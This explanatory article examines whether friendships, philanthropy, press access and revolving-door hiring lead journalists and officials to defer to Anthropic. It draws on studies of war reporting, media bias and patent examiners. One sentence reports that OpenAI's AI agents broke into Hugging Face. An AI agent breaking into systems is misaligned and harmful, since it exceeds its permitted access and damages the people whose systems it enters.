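# Social ties, press access and job moves: do they make journalists and officials defer to safety-focused AI labs?

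## What the claim is and who is involved

Anthropic is an American company that builds advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including the chatbot Claude, and says it exists to prevent serious harm from AI. Reporters cover it, think-tank analysts study the rules it wants, and government institutes test its models. Critics argue that many of these people trust the company because they share friends, funders and career paths with it and get privileged access to it, and that its conduct has not earned that trust. Some make the same argument about the early years of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, when it made similar promises.

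A safety-focused lab is an AI developer that presents itself as focused on safety. Deferring to such a lab means trusting it more, or scrutinizing it less, than the evidence about its conduct justifies.

Critics differ in what they allege. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, wrote for the conservative Washington Examiner that Anthropic's allies back organisations that warn the public about AI. Wilcox (2026), in the opinion column *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, went further and described donor money, think tanks, funded reporters and hired ex-officials as parts of one long campaign to shape regulation. From the left, Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026) objects that four trustees elect most of Anthropic's board and that one of them runs a national security think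 tank. Some of the company's opponents have interests of their own. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, reported on an effort to cast Dario Amodei, the chief executive, as the face of AI "doomerism". The motives on either side don't settle whether the critics' facts are right or the company's conduct is sound.

In its strongest form, the claim is that labs gain deference through ordinary social trust, without a campaign or bribes. Outsiders see little of what happens inside a lab, and most of what they do see comes from the lab or from people it lets in. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says that companies can limit the access even of independent evaluators they invite, and can dispense with their evaluations. When people have little evidence, they judge character instead, and they tend to rely on friends and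 colleagues to do so. A lab whose staff come from the same circles as its overseers therefore starts with trust that a stranger would have to earn. The lab's safety mission adds to that trust, since an official who fears an AI catastrophe may see the lab as an ally. Errors can also compound when a reporter checks a claim with an analyst who got it from an official. If all three know the lab through the same circle, readers may mistake one opinion for three independent ones.

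### Anthropic and its origin in OpenAI

OpenAI itself began as a safety project. Elon Musk helped create it in 2015 after warning for years that AI might threaten humanity, according to The Standard's *Effective Altruism*. Seven of its employees, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, later left because they wanted a company that put safety more clearly first, and they started Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, "but we aren't confident it will go well".

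Anthropic staff have argued that the best way to keep powerful models safe is to develop them first, with safety in mind, according to Albergotti's *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact* (2025). The company calls itself "safety-first" in *Making AI systems you can rely on* and says it wants a "race to the top", in which developers compete to be the safest. Critics say that safety talk and regulation help Anthropic consolidate power and raise its value, Albergotti also reported.

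Anthropic was worth $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market, 19 November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). It is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance shareholders' interests against the public good. Its stockholders share the power to elect its board with a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A great deal of money now depends on whether people trust the company, though none of these facts settles whether it deserves that trust.

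### Effective altruism and Coefficient Giving

Much of the argument concerns effective altruism (EA), a movement that directs money and careers to where its members think they will do the most good. *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026), a newsletter hostile to EA, gives the movement's own definition: using "evidence and reason to find the most effective ways to help others". The Standard traces the idea to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also make sacrifices for strangers abroad, because distance makes no moral difference. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left finance to found GiveWell, which analyses how much good charities do. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at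 least a tenth of their income.

Effective altruism (EA) has three main causes: global poverty, factory-farmed animals, and catastrophes that could strike all of humanity, including those caused by AI. EA overlaps with rationalism, an online community around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned since the 2000s that a superintelligent machine could wipe people out. Dario Amodei says he is not part of EA, though several of Anthropic's founders have close personal ties to it.

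The movement's best-known funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said the couple had given more than $4 billion through it and claimed to have "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety from 2015 onwards. AI has never been its main expense. Most of the money has gone to global health, as The Independent's *Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free advice* notes, though the grant-maker has also been a major supporter of the EA community.

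The couple also put money into the labs. Their foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit in 2017, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. In early 2025 they moved the Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest", as Tuna put it. The stake was worth an estimated $500 million that November. So the same two people have paid for outside work on AI safety and held a stake in a company affected by that work, a tie they have discussed publicly.

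### The safety institutes

Two governments have bodies that test advanced AI models, and both bodies have changed their names. Under President Biden, the US Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI). The Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained of regulation "under the guise of national security" in a statement quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. Within weeks, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its current name.

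The institute's scientists examine unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. According to its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the institute is responsible for making voluntary agreements with developers and serves as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. Because it needs the companies' consent to test their models, it has a reason to stay on good terms with them. The institute also has little money and, after a political dispute over its leadership, no permanent director.

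Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic* reported that ministers announced the change together with a new agreement between the government and Anthropic. A different part of government, the Sovereign AI unit, had negotiated the agreement. AISI is much larger than its American counterpart, CAISI. The Associated Press figures put CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts AISI at almost six times CAISI's budget and over three times its staff. Like CAISI, AISI has no direct regulatory powers.

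### Four channels

Shared community is the broadest of the ties that critics describe. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco early in 2026. That was more than twice the number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta Superintelligence Labs combined. People tend to believe those they like, and to excuse in a friend what they would hold against a stranger. Vocabulary matters too, because a writer who uses "race to the top" as a neutral description has accepted the disputable theory that another competitor at the frontier makes everyone safer. Cultural capture is the term for officials coming to share an industry's outlook through identity, status and relationships, without any payment.

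Donor money can influence grantees without any instruction from the donor. A foundation picks people whose concerns match its own, and a grantee who hopes for renewal can guess which findings would disappoint it. Newsrooms that take such money often promise an editorial firewall, a rule that funders have no say in what a reporter covers or writes. The rule can stop a funder from intervening, but grantees can still guess what the funder would dislike. Money not yet given may matter too. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which comes to $112 billion at the offer price, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, and many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. A non-profit that hopes for some of this money has a reason to be agreeable now, before there is any grant to disclose.

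Privileged access affects reporters most directly. Access journalism is reporting that depends on interviews, visits or exclusives that the subject can grant or withhold. A reporter may soften a sentence to keep that access even if no one has threatened to withdraw it, because a competitor would then get the next story. It is hard to tell from an article whether this has happened. Albergotti's article on Anthropic's economic research programme was labelled "Exclusive", which could mean that the company offered him the story or that he found it himself, and it still included the critics' charge about power and valuation. Government testers face similar pressure, because they too see unreleased models by agreement.

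The remaining channel is job moves between government and the companies it oversees or buys from, known as the revolving door. An official who hopes for a post at a lab may go easy on it before anyone makes an offer, and a former lab employee now in government may assume, out of habit, that old colleagues mean well. Wilcox names two former Biden administration officials whom Anthropic hired, Tarun Chhabra and Elizabeth Kelly. Their hiring shows that officials can move to a lab, but it would take evidence from their time in office to show whether that prospect changed how either of them acted.

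### What can look like deference

Two people may agree because they reached the same view separately. Someone who decided in 2015 that AI could be catastrophic will probably favour mandatory testing today, and if Anthropic favours it too, neither need have influenced the other. Publication dates can help rule out influence, because a friendship, grant or job cannot have produced a view that the person published before it began.

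Officials may also accept a lab's account because it is correct and they know enough to see that. Few people outside the companies have trained or tested the largest models, so a competent institute will hire some who have. Transformer says the American institute has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who used to lead work at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions. Banning former lab staff from such institutes would remove their ties to the labs, but also much of the institutes' expertise.

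Finally, heavy coverage of a company may only mean that it is making news. The National's *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026) reported that Anthropic sold $107 billion of shares, counting a private investment, against SpaceX's $86 billion. Editors had reason to cover a record flotation whether or not they had social ties to the company. The same article reported that about 80 researchers, executives and academics had called Anthropic reckless the day before. The amount a newspaper prints about a company is therefore a poor measure of deference, and what it leaves out and how hard it presses the company are better ones.

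### The selection problem

People who already worry about AI risk are more likely to join the EA community, work at a safety-focused lab, take a grant to study that risk, or test models for a government. The same people will therefore tend to have both ties to the labs and sympathetic opinions of them, even if the ties don't affect their opinions.

A made-up example shows how strong this can be. Imagine 200 policy analysts, of whom 100 worry about an AI catastrophe and 100 do not. Among the worried, 60 have friends at the lab and 80% support a testing law that the lab wants. Among the others, 10 have friends there and 20% support the law. Suppose friendship changes nobody's mind, so each group's rate of support is the same with or without friends at the lab. Of the 70 analysts with friends there, 50 support the law (48 worried and 2 not), or 71%. Of the 130 without, 50 support it (32 worried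 and 18 not), or 38%. Comparing only those two percentages would suggest that friendship nearly doubles support, even though it has no effect in this example.

One way around this problem is to compare people who are equally worried about AI and differ only in whether they have the tie. Another is to look at questions where worry about AI and favour towards the lab would lead to different answers. Whether Anthropic has kept its promises is a much better question for this than whether to pass a testing law, which both worried people and Anthropic may want. A worried person with no stake in the company has good reason to judge strictly whether it has kept them. Membership of the EA community does not guarantee deference. On the EA Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF* includes the charge that Anthropic's leaders gave early supporters the impression that they would not push the frontier,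 and then did. If people with ties to the company were more lenient about a broken promise than equally worried outsiders, that would be harder to explain by selection.

### Four questions for each case

1. Do records document the tie? A grant list, an employment history or the person's own statement will do. An allegation without a first-hand source remains an allegation.
2. Did the person or the employer disclose it? Disclosure lets readers make allowance, though it cannot prove that the tie had no effect, and silence cannot prove that it had one. Transformer, for example, told readers in the middle of its article on Anthropic's wealth that Coefficient Giving is its own main funder.
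3. Did conduct differ from a comparison case? That means either an untied person who faced the same facts or a rival company that the same person judged.
4. What else could explain the difference? Earlier beliefs, better information, a deadline and a real difference between two companies are the usual candidates.

Much of the published criticism focuses on the first question. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* examined two non-profits that supported a July 2026 open letter in which 1,300 lab employees asked the government to slow the automation of AI research. It linked the non-profits to EA through forum accounts, past jobs, donations and funders, and alleged a premeditated effort. Such links can show that people know one another, but showing coordination that mattered would require evidence that the letter would have been different, or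 would not have existed, without them. The signatories also had a public reason to act, because a week earlier OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had disclosed a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents.

An invented case illustrates all four questions. A foundation pays part of a newspaper reporter's salary, and the foundation's main donor owns shares in a lab. When the lab revises its safety policy, the reporter's article praises the new testing schedule but omits that the lab has dropped a promise to pause dangerous work. The foundation's grant list names her post, which confirms the tie, and the newspaper tells readers about the funding in a note under her articles. Two reporters without such funding cover the same policy that week, and both put the dropped promise near the top of their articles.

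That difference is some evidence of deference, but the other two reporters may hold different views about AI. Her own earlier work is a better check. Six months before, when a rival lab dropped a similar promise, she led her article with it. Her beliefs and knowledge were much the same both times, so the remaining explanations are differences between the companies or in the circumstances. Perhaps the rival's promise was firmer, or she had only two hours to write this article, or an editor cut the paragraph about the promise. If her draft contains that paragraph, the case against her fails. If it does not, and the other explanations fail too, deference is the most likely explanation, though the cause might be her wish for the next interview rather than the donor. If the other two reporters had also left the promise out, the first thing to check would be the press release that all three had.

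## What studies of other fields found about access, funding and job moves

Researchers have measured the effect of ties like these in war reporting, business news, patent examination and financial regulation. Those fields produce hundreds or thousands of comparable articles and decisions, so researchers can compare people with and without a tie, or compare how one person treats different companies. The better studies give some idea of how much shared quarters, a loan or a future job changes what people do.

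### Reporters who depend on their subjects

When the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, the Pentagon placed more than 600 journalists inside combat units. These "embedded" reporters lived, ate and travelled with the soldiers who protected them. *Embedding Journalists in Military Combat Units* (Pfau, Haigh and colleagues, 2004) compared 291 articles by embedded and non-embedded reporters in four large American newspapers. The articles covered the first five days of the Iraq invasion, of the 2001 operations in Afghanistan and of the 1991 Gulf War ground campaign. Coders rated each article's tone toward the military on a seven-point scale. Embedded reporters' articles were more favourable, averaging 4.27 compared with 3.42 for the others.

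That gap is about one standard deviation, which is large for a study of this kind. But the midpoint of the scale is 4, so the typical embedded article was only mildly favourable and the typical other article mildly unfavourable. Embedding made an even bigger difference to what reporters wrote about. Pfau and colleagues also rated how "episodic" each article was, meaning how much it focused on particular people and events instead of the wider context. Embedded reporters' articles scored 4.56 out of 5 and the others 2.82. Some of the favourable tone may come from that choice of subject, because an article about a tired young soldier tends to sound more sympathetic than one about strategy or civilian deaths, whoever writes it.

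The study has two weaknesses. First, the coders were Defense Department public affairs staff taking a course at the lead author's university. Pfau and colleagues reply that any bias toward the military would have raised the scores of both groups. But the coders worked out each reporter's status from the article, so they could have known who was embedded when they judged the tone. Second, the comparison of reporters includes the same number of articles as the comparison of wars (271 for tone), which suggests that the non-embedded group includes articles about Afghanistan and the Gulf War. If so, part of the gap between embedded and non-embedded reporters may come from differences between the wars.

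Overall coverage of the Iraq invasion was no more favorable than coverage of the earlier wars. It averaged 3.70, against 3.50 for Afghanistan and 3.90 for the Gulf War, even though the Pentagon embedded reporters on a larger scale than ever before. Access may therefore soften articles by reporters who have it without softening press coverage as a whole, as long as enough reporters work without it.

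Business reporters rely on companies for information. In *Meet the Press*, Call, Emett and colleagues surveyed financial journalists, who reported that they routinely use private phone calls with managers and often suffer for writing unfavourable articles. Talking Biz News, which puts the number of respondents at 462, adds that companies often cut reporters off after negative stories. This is good evidence that journalists feel pressure from companies, but it can't show how many gave in.

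The economists Alexander Dyck and Luigi Zingales argued in *The Bubble and the Media* (2002) that many reporters favor the companies they cover. According to their abstract, which Monck quotes on his blog, corporate reporters have strong incentives to give companies' news a positive spin in exchange for private information. The bias should be worst in booms, when that information is worth most. If they are right, coverage should be softest in the months around a record flotation like Anthropic's.

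Access can also make reporters better informed. Li (2015), in *The Hidden Face of the Media*, analysed 296,497 Wall Street Journal articles and found that those by experienced, reputable reporters were more informative about companies' future earnings. The same reporters relied more heavily on first-hand access to management. Executives may be more willing to talk to able reporters, so access may not be what made the articles more informative. Still, the finding weakens the case for treating a quotation from an executive as a sign of deference. Li could distinguish knowledge from flattery by using the earnings that companies later published, but no similar results come out a few months later to show whether a reporter was right to trust a lab's safety culture.

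### Advertisers, lenders and owners

Of the ways money reaches newsrooms, researchers have studied the commercial ones most closely. Focke, Niessen-Ruenzi and Ruenzi (2014), in *A Friendly Turn*, found that newspapers covered companies that advertised with them more positively than companies that did not. Most of the difference appeared when a company had bad news, which newspapers reported less negatively if the company was an advertiser. Newspapers' concern for their reputation reduced the bias but did not remove it.

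Loans seem to have a similar effect. In *Media Capture by Banks*, Durante, Fabiani and Peydró compared how leading newspapers in several European countries covered earnings announcements by their lenders and by other banks. Relative to their coverage of other banks, newspapers were more likely to cover their own lender's results when it reported a profit than when it reported a loss. Financial newspapers showed this bias as well as general ones, so having expert readers did not prevent it. The results are provisional because this is a discussion paper. But by starting from the announcements, the researchers could detect losses that newspapers left out, which they would have missed by reading only the published articles.

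An owner's interests can also affect how a newspaper covers the owner's rivals. News Corp., a media conglomerate, took over the Wall Street Journal in 2007. Kedia and Kim (2024) compared the Journal's articles with similar reporting in the New York Times, which had not changed hands, and found that the Journal became significantly more negative about News Corp.'s competitors. A study of only the Journal's coverage of News Corp. would have missed this. A reporter who favoured Anthropic might likewise cover it neutrally but be harsher on OpenAI.

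A foundation that pays for a reporter's post gives because it cares about the subject, whereas a bank that lends to a newspaper wants its loan repaid whatever the paper prints. The foundation's money would therefore probably affect which subjects get covered more than the tone toward any particular company. The link to a lab is also less direct, because a reporter whose salary comes from a donor with a stake in Anthropic would have to soften an article for a company that isn't paying her. The commercial studies make donor influence plausible and suggest looking for it in the handling of bad news, but their effect sizes can't be applied to foundation funding.

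### Patent examiners and the firms that later hire them

Job moves are easy to count, but finding out whether a future job affects an official's decisions requires looking at the decisions. Chicago Booth's *Should We Stop the Revolving Door* cites a study of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces American securities law. Over five years, former SEC staff filed 789 notices that they intended to represent outside companies before the agency. The article adds that there was no proof of a quid pro quo.

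Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) studied the US patent office in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture*. Patent examiners decide whether an inventor gets a patent and how broad it will be. Inventors usually hire a law firm to file the application, and the firm's name appears on the cover page of the correspondence. Many examiners later leave for such firms, which pay much better. Tabakovic and Wollmann linked just over a million applications, mostly from 2001 to 2015, to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners.

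Examiners who later left for a firm had an overall grant rate about 4.5 percentage points higher than those who stayed. Tabakovic and Wollmann are rightly reluctant to read this as capture, because those who left may have been more lenient for reasons unrelated to jobs. Comparing firms that hire examiners with firms that do not has a similar flaw, since a firm that can afford former examiners may also write better applications.

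Using both comparisons at once solves this problem. Suppose there are two patent examiners, Ann and Ben, and two law firms, A and B. Ann will later join firm A, and Ben will stay at the patent office.

| | Grants to firm A | Grants to firm B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (later joins A) | 80% | 66% | 14 points |
| Ben (stays) | 70% | 65% | 5 points |

Ben has no reason to favour A, so his 5-point difference is an estimate of how much better A's applications are. Ann's difference is 14 points. Her general leniency can't explain it, because she would be just as lenient with B. Subtracting Ben's 5 points leaves 9 points that neither Ann's leniency nor the quality of A's applications explains.

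Tabakovic and Wollmann made the same subtraction across the whole data set with a regression, which can be written in words:

*chance of a grant = examiner's usual rate + firm's usual rate + year + β × (this firm later hires this examiner) + everything else*

The estimated effect, β, was 8.45 percentage points, or about 12.6% more grants, after adjusting for examiner, firm and year. Without the adjustments for individual examiners and firms, it was 11.9 points. The simpler comparison therefore exaggerated the effect, but most of it remained after the adjustments.

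An examiner could look generous to a future employer without lowering any standard by picking its easiest applications. This is unlikely because the patent office sends each application to a specialised unit and then assigns it more or less at random to one of that unit's examiners. An examiner and a firm might still suit each other for some innocent reason, and Tabakovic and Wollmann ran several further checks on this.

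| Check | Result | Innocent explanation it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Other firms in the same postal district as the eventual employer | Grant rate 5.0 points higher, though these firms never hired the examiner | The examiner admired one firm's work |
| Good and bad years for private hiring | Extra leniency toward the future employer averaged 16 points in strong years and 7.4 in weak ones | The examiner had a fixed liking for the firm |
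| Firms near the examiner's old college | Leavers granted more to nearby firms; examiners who stayed did not | The examiner came to like a firm because its applications were good |
| Later citations of the patents | 21–27% fewer for patents granted to the future employer | The future employer had better inventions |

The link to the hiring cycle is the most informative of these findings, because the hope of a job should matter more when firms are recruiting, while a shared outlook or an old friendship should matter as much in a recession as in a boom. Tabakovic and Wollmann write that tacit understandings or social norms would produce the same pattern as an explicit bargain. For example, an examiner may avoid annoying someone he will soon want a favour from. Chicago Booth's article nevertheless presents the study as the missing proof of a quid pro quo.

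The paper has not gone through peer review, and some of its estimates are weaker than others. Examiners also seemed to make future employers narrow their patents less, but Tabakovic and Wollmann concede in their appendix that some of those figures shrink when they limit the influence of extreme values. The main estimate's standard error implies a wide 95% range, roughly 3 to 14 points, because only a small share of the million applications paired an examiner with a future employer.

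The size of the effect also limits what one can conclude about any one person. Suppose a firm would normally win 67 of 100 applications but wins about 75 from an examiner it later hires. Only about one in nine of those 75 grants is due to the tie, so citing a single grant as proof of favouritism would usually be wrong, even in the field with the clearest evidence that favouritism exists.

### When the prospect of a job makes officials tougher

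Studies of other job moves give mixed results. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite a study by Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) of credit-rating analysts, who judge how likely companies are to repay their debts. Analysts gave higher ratings to companies they later joined, but only by about a tenth of a standard deviation. A related study by Kempf found a similar bias among analysts of another type of debt, but the analysts who later moved were also more accurate overall. Similarly, in the patent data, patents granted by examiners who later left drew 6–9% more citations than their colleagues' patents, except for those granted to future or prospective employers. A ban on such moves might therefore lead an agency to lose some of its best people, one reason Tabakovic and Wollmann decline to recommend a ban.

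Past jobs can matter as well as future ones. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator earned less after that senator left office. The lobbyists knew as much about law and procedure as before, so the drop suggests that clients had been paying for the connection to the senator. The study did not measure whether the senator did anything in return.

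The hope of a private job may also make officials stricter. Defence firms that recruit from the SEC want lawyers who can build and take apart difficult cases, and a government lawyer can show that skill by winning such cases rather than settling on easy terms. DeHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal (2015) tested this argument on SEC civil litigation. According to Tabakovic and Wollmann's summary, they found that law firms that defend companies against the SEC tend to hire its harsher lawyers. This finding is about how tough the lawyers were in general, and doesn't establish whether they went easier on defendants represented by the firms they hoped to join.

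The two results can both be right, because the jobs reward different things. A patent examiner who rejects an application displeases the firm that filed it and impresses hardly anyone else, whereas an SEC lawyer works in open court, where rivals and future employers can watch. Bank examiners may differ again. Tabakovic and Wollmann report that earlier studies of them, which compared states or periods, tended to find no evidence of capture. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) finds the same pattern in the wider literature, where judgements of the revolving door vary by agency.

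A government scientist who tests AI models probably has career incentives both to find flaws and to avoid criticizing labs in public. Finding a dangerous flaw that the developer missed shows skill that labs would want to hire. Publicly contradicting a lab's safety claims would bring less reward and might rule out a job there. If career incentives matter in the safety institutes, their scientists might test rigorously in private but use mild language in public.

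### Shared outlook without any payment

The legal scholar James Kwak set out the theory of cultural capture in a 2014 chapter about financial regulation before the 2008 crisis. Under this theory, regulators may favour the views of people they see as part of their own group, people whose status they admire, or people they know socially. A regulator who went to the same university as the bankers, thinks they are brilliant and meets them at dinner may sincerely come to believe that light regulation serves the public, without breaking any rule or having anything to disclose.

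The theory of cultural capture is very hard to test. An official who adopted the industry's view out of admiration will behave much like one who adopted it because the arguments were good. Researchers can compare decisions before and after a loan or a job because it has a date, but an outlook forms gradually. And if everyone in an agency has absorbed the same outlook, nobody inside it can serve as a comparison. Claims about cultural capture therefore tend to be cautious. For example, the CLS Blue Sky Blog cites Randall and Thomas (2019) as contending that the revolving door among heads of SEC divisions "may expose regulators to cultural biases", which doesn't indicate how large the risk is.

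The Iraq study comes closest to showing how social ties affect reporting, because Pfau and colleagues expected reporters to absorb their units' values and quote one who said of the soldiers, "We know these people." But those reporters also depended on the soldiers for their lives and saw only what the soldiers saw. The study can't separate the effects of affection, dependence and the change in subject matter.

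A convincing test would need a group tie that did not result from people's opinions. The college check in the patent study is a good model, because examiners had picked their colleges before they judged any applications. Membership of the effective altruism community would work much less well, because people join it partly for their opinions.

### What carries over to AI

Most of the statistical methods used in these studies do not carry over to AI. The American institute tests models from only a handful of developers, and no office allocates those models at random among hundreds of examiners. Even with random allocation, there would be far too few decisions. By a standard sample-size calculation, a researcher would need about 440 decisions involving a tie and 440 without one to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in approvals from 67% to 75.5%. Reporters publish stories more often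 than institutes issue decisions, but the stories aren't assigned at random either, because editors and reporters choose their subjects and companies choose whom to invite. There is also no later measure of quality that both sides accept, comparable to patent citations or company earnings.

Researchers can still borrow the method of comparing how one person treats two rivals, such as in a reporter's articles on Anthropic and on OpenAI. They can also use the dates when a tie began and ended, since the end can reveal as much as the beginning, as it did for the senators' former staff.

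Comparing an official's treatment of different labs can miss favouritism. Patent examiners were lenient toward the firm that later hired them, but also toward neighbouring firms that might have hired them. Similarly, an official who later joins Anthropic may earlier have hoped for an offer from OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and may have gone easy on all three. His treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI would then look the same, and one would wrongly conclude that he hadn't favoured Anthropic. For job moves, a better comparison is with a colleague who faced the same decision and had no plans to leave government, if records of both people's advice survive.

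## Friendship, marriage and philanthropy around Anthropic's founders

The fullest early record of the personal ties around Anthropic predates the company by four years. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, explained in *OpenAI general support* why it had recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI. In a two-sentence section of "relationship disclosures" near the end, it said that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also its technical advisers, and that both lived in the same house as its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

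### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy made a broader offer to pay $10 million a year for three years toward OpenAI's general costs. In return, Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, published the same terms in its own grant entry.

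Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant depended on this partnership. It also expected the "informal relationships" between the two staffs to make communication easier. Its write-up declares the same friendships as a conflict of interest.

It is unclear whether the friendships affected the decision. Open Philanthropy said it relied heavily on its technical advisers in judging that OpenAI and DeepMind were the two labs that best fitted its criteria. It did not say which ones, so it is not known whether Amodei and Christiano helped to assess their own employer, OpenAI. But an adviser without ties would probably have picked the same two labs in 2017. Comparing OpenAI with DeepMind does little to show whether the friendships affected the funding, because DeepMind belonged to Google and had no independent non-profit board for a donor to join.

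The grant was much larger than Open Philanthropy's earlier grants for work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy explained that if transformative AI arrived within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that only studied the risks. That forecast has held up well, which makes it harder to argue that only friendship could explain the sum, though it doesn't show whether the board seat made OpenAI safer.

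Open Philanthropy's softened disagreement with OpenAI is more suggestive. When OpenAI launched in 2015, Open Philanthropy disagreed with its emphasis on distributing AI widely, because secrecy might sometimes be needed to prevent accidents or misuse. By 2017 it was "no longer aware of any clear disagreements". It cited newer OpenAI publications that had moved toward its own view. If so, the lab had moved toward the funder's position, rather than the funder going easy on its friends, as a critic might suspect.

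Readers could allow for all this because Open Philanthropy had disclosed the house and the engagement. Under a policy it adopted in August 2017, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing relationship disclosures with its grants and removed most of the old ones from its website. Staff still had to declare relationships internally, but EA Forum commenters complained that the policy did not require recusal, so employees with a personal interest could still take part in the decision. Internal disclosure can help colleagues correct for a tie, but outsiders cannot check whether they did.

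### From OpenAI to Anthropic

Karnofsky was still running Open Philanthropy when the Amodeis and their colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021. His wife and his brother-in-law now led a company in the field where he gave out grants. The other main ties are these:

| Tie | Date | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei signed the Giving What We Can pledge, as its 43rd member | By early 2015 | The organisation's public list of members |
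| Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested in Anthropic | 2021 | Announcements and press reports |
| Karnofsky joined Anthropic, where he works on safety policy | January 2025 | Press reports, including one in Wired |
| Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle | Early 2025 | A press report quoting Tuna |
| Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged 80% of their equity to charity | By March 2025 | The founders' own published conversation |

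Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million. He, Tallinn and a third early investor, Sam Bankman-Fried, were among the largest donors to effective altruist causes. Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, later collapsed in one of the biggest financial frauds in American history. The shares these investors bought became extremely valuable, and an investor who cared only about profit would have been glad to buy them, so these ties don't show that the investors did the company a favour.

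The investments give the donors a reason to want Anthropic to succeed. Moving the stake into a non-profit vehicle partly solves that problem, because Moskovitz and Tuna no longer stand to profit from it personally. But if the vehicle eventually gives the money away, a higher share price still means more money for causes they support.

The founders' own pledges now matter more than the early investors' money. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists each co-founder's shareholding at the end of September 2026, and the seven holdings are nearly equal, at 241 to 245 million shares. The founders' pledges, worth $112 billion at the offer price, therefore come to about $16 billion each. Daniela Amodei's pledge alone is over 500 times the 2017 grant. In 2017 a philanthropist was deciding whether to fund a lab where friends worked, and the people at that lab are now among the largest prospective philanthropists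 in the world.

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, examined the contracts attached to Anthropic's stock-market filing and found two in which charitable shareholders irrevocably gave Dario Amodei their votes. Those two charities therefore can't use their shares to vote against him, though the practical effect is probably small while the founders together control a majority of votes on general matters.

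### The 2025 dispute over candour

Wired asked Anthropic's leaders about effective altruism for a long article published in March 2025. Daniela Amodei replied that she was not the expert on it, didn't identify with the terminology, and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization or anything".

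In the same passage, Wired reported that Daniela Amodei's husband had co-founded one of the movement's best-known philanthropies and now worked at Anthropic, and that Askell's former husband was William MacAskill, one of the movement's originators. The magazine had plenty of access to the company's leaders but, at least in this passage, did not defer to them. It put their answers next to facts that made them look evasive.

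A widely supported post on the EA Forum then accused Anthropic of playing down the connection. Its author accepted that the Amodeis were free to reject the label, but said they had given readers a false impression of how close the connection was, when they could have said that many people at Anthropic are motivated by EA principles. The author added that the episode made it harder to trust the company to be honest when more was at stake.

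The post's roughly ten pieces of evidence vary in strength. The shared house, the marriage, the investments and the seats on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust connect particular people. The early pledges by Dario Amodei and Askell show what they believed a decade earlier. Other items, such as Anthropic hiring someone to study the welfare of AI models, only show that the company and the movement are interested in the same things.

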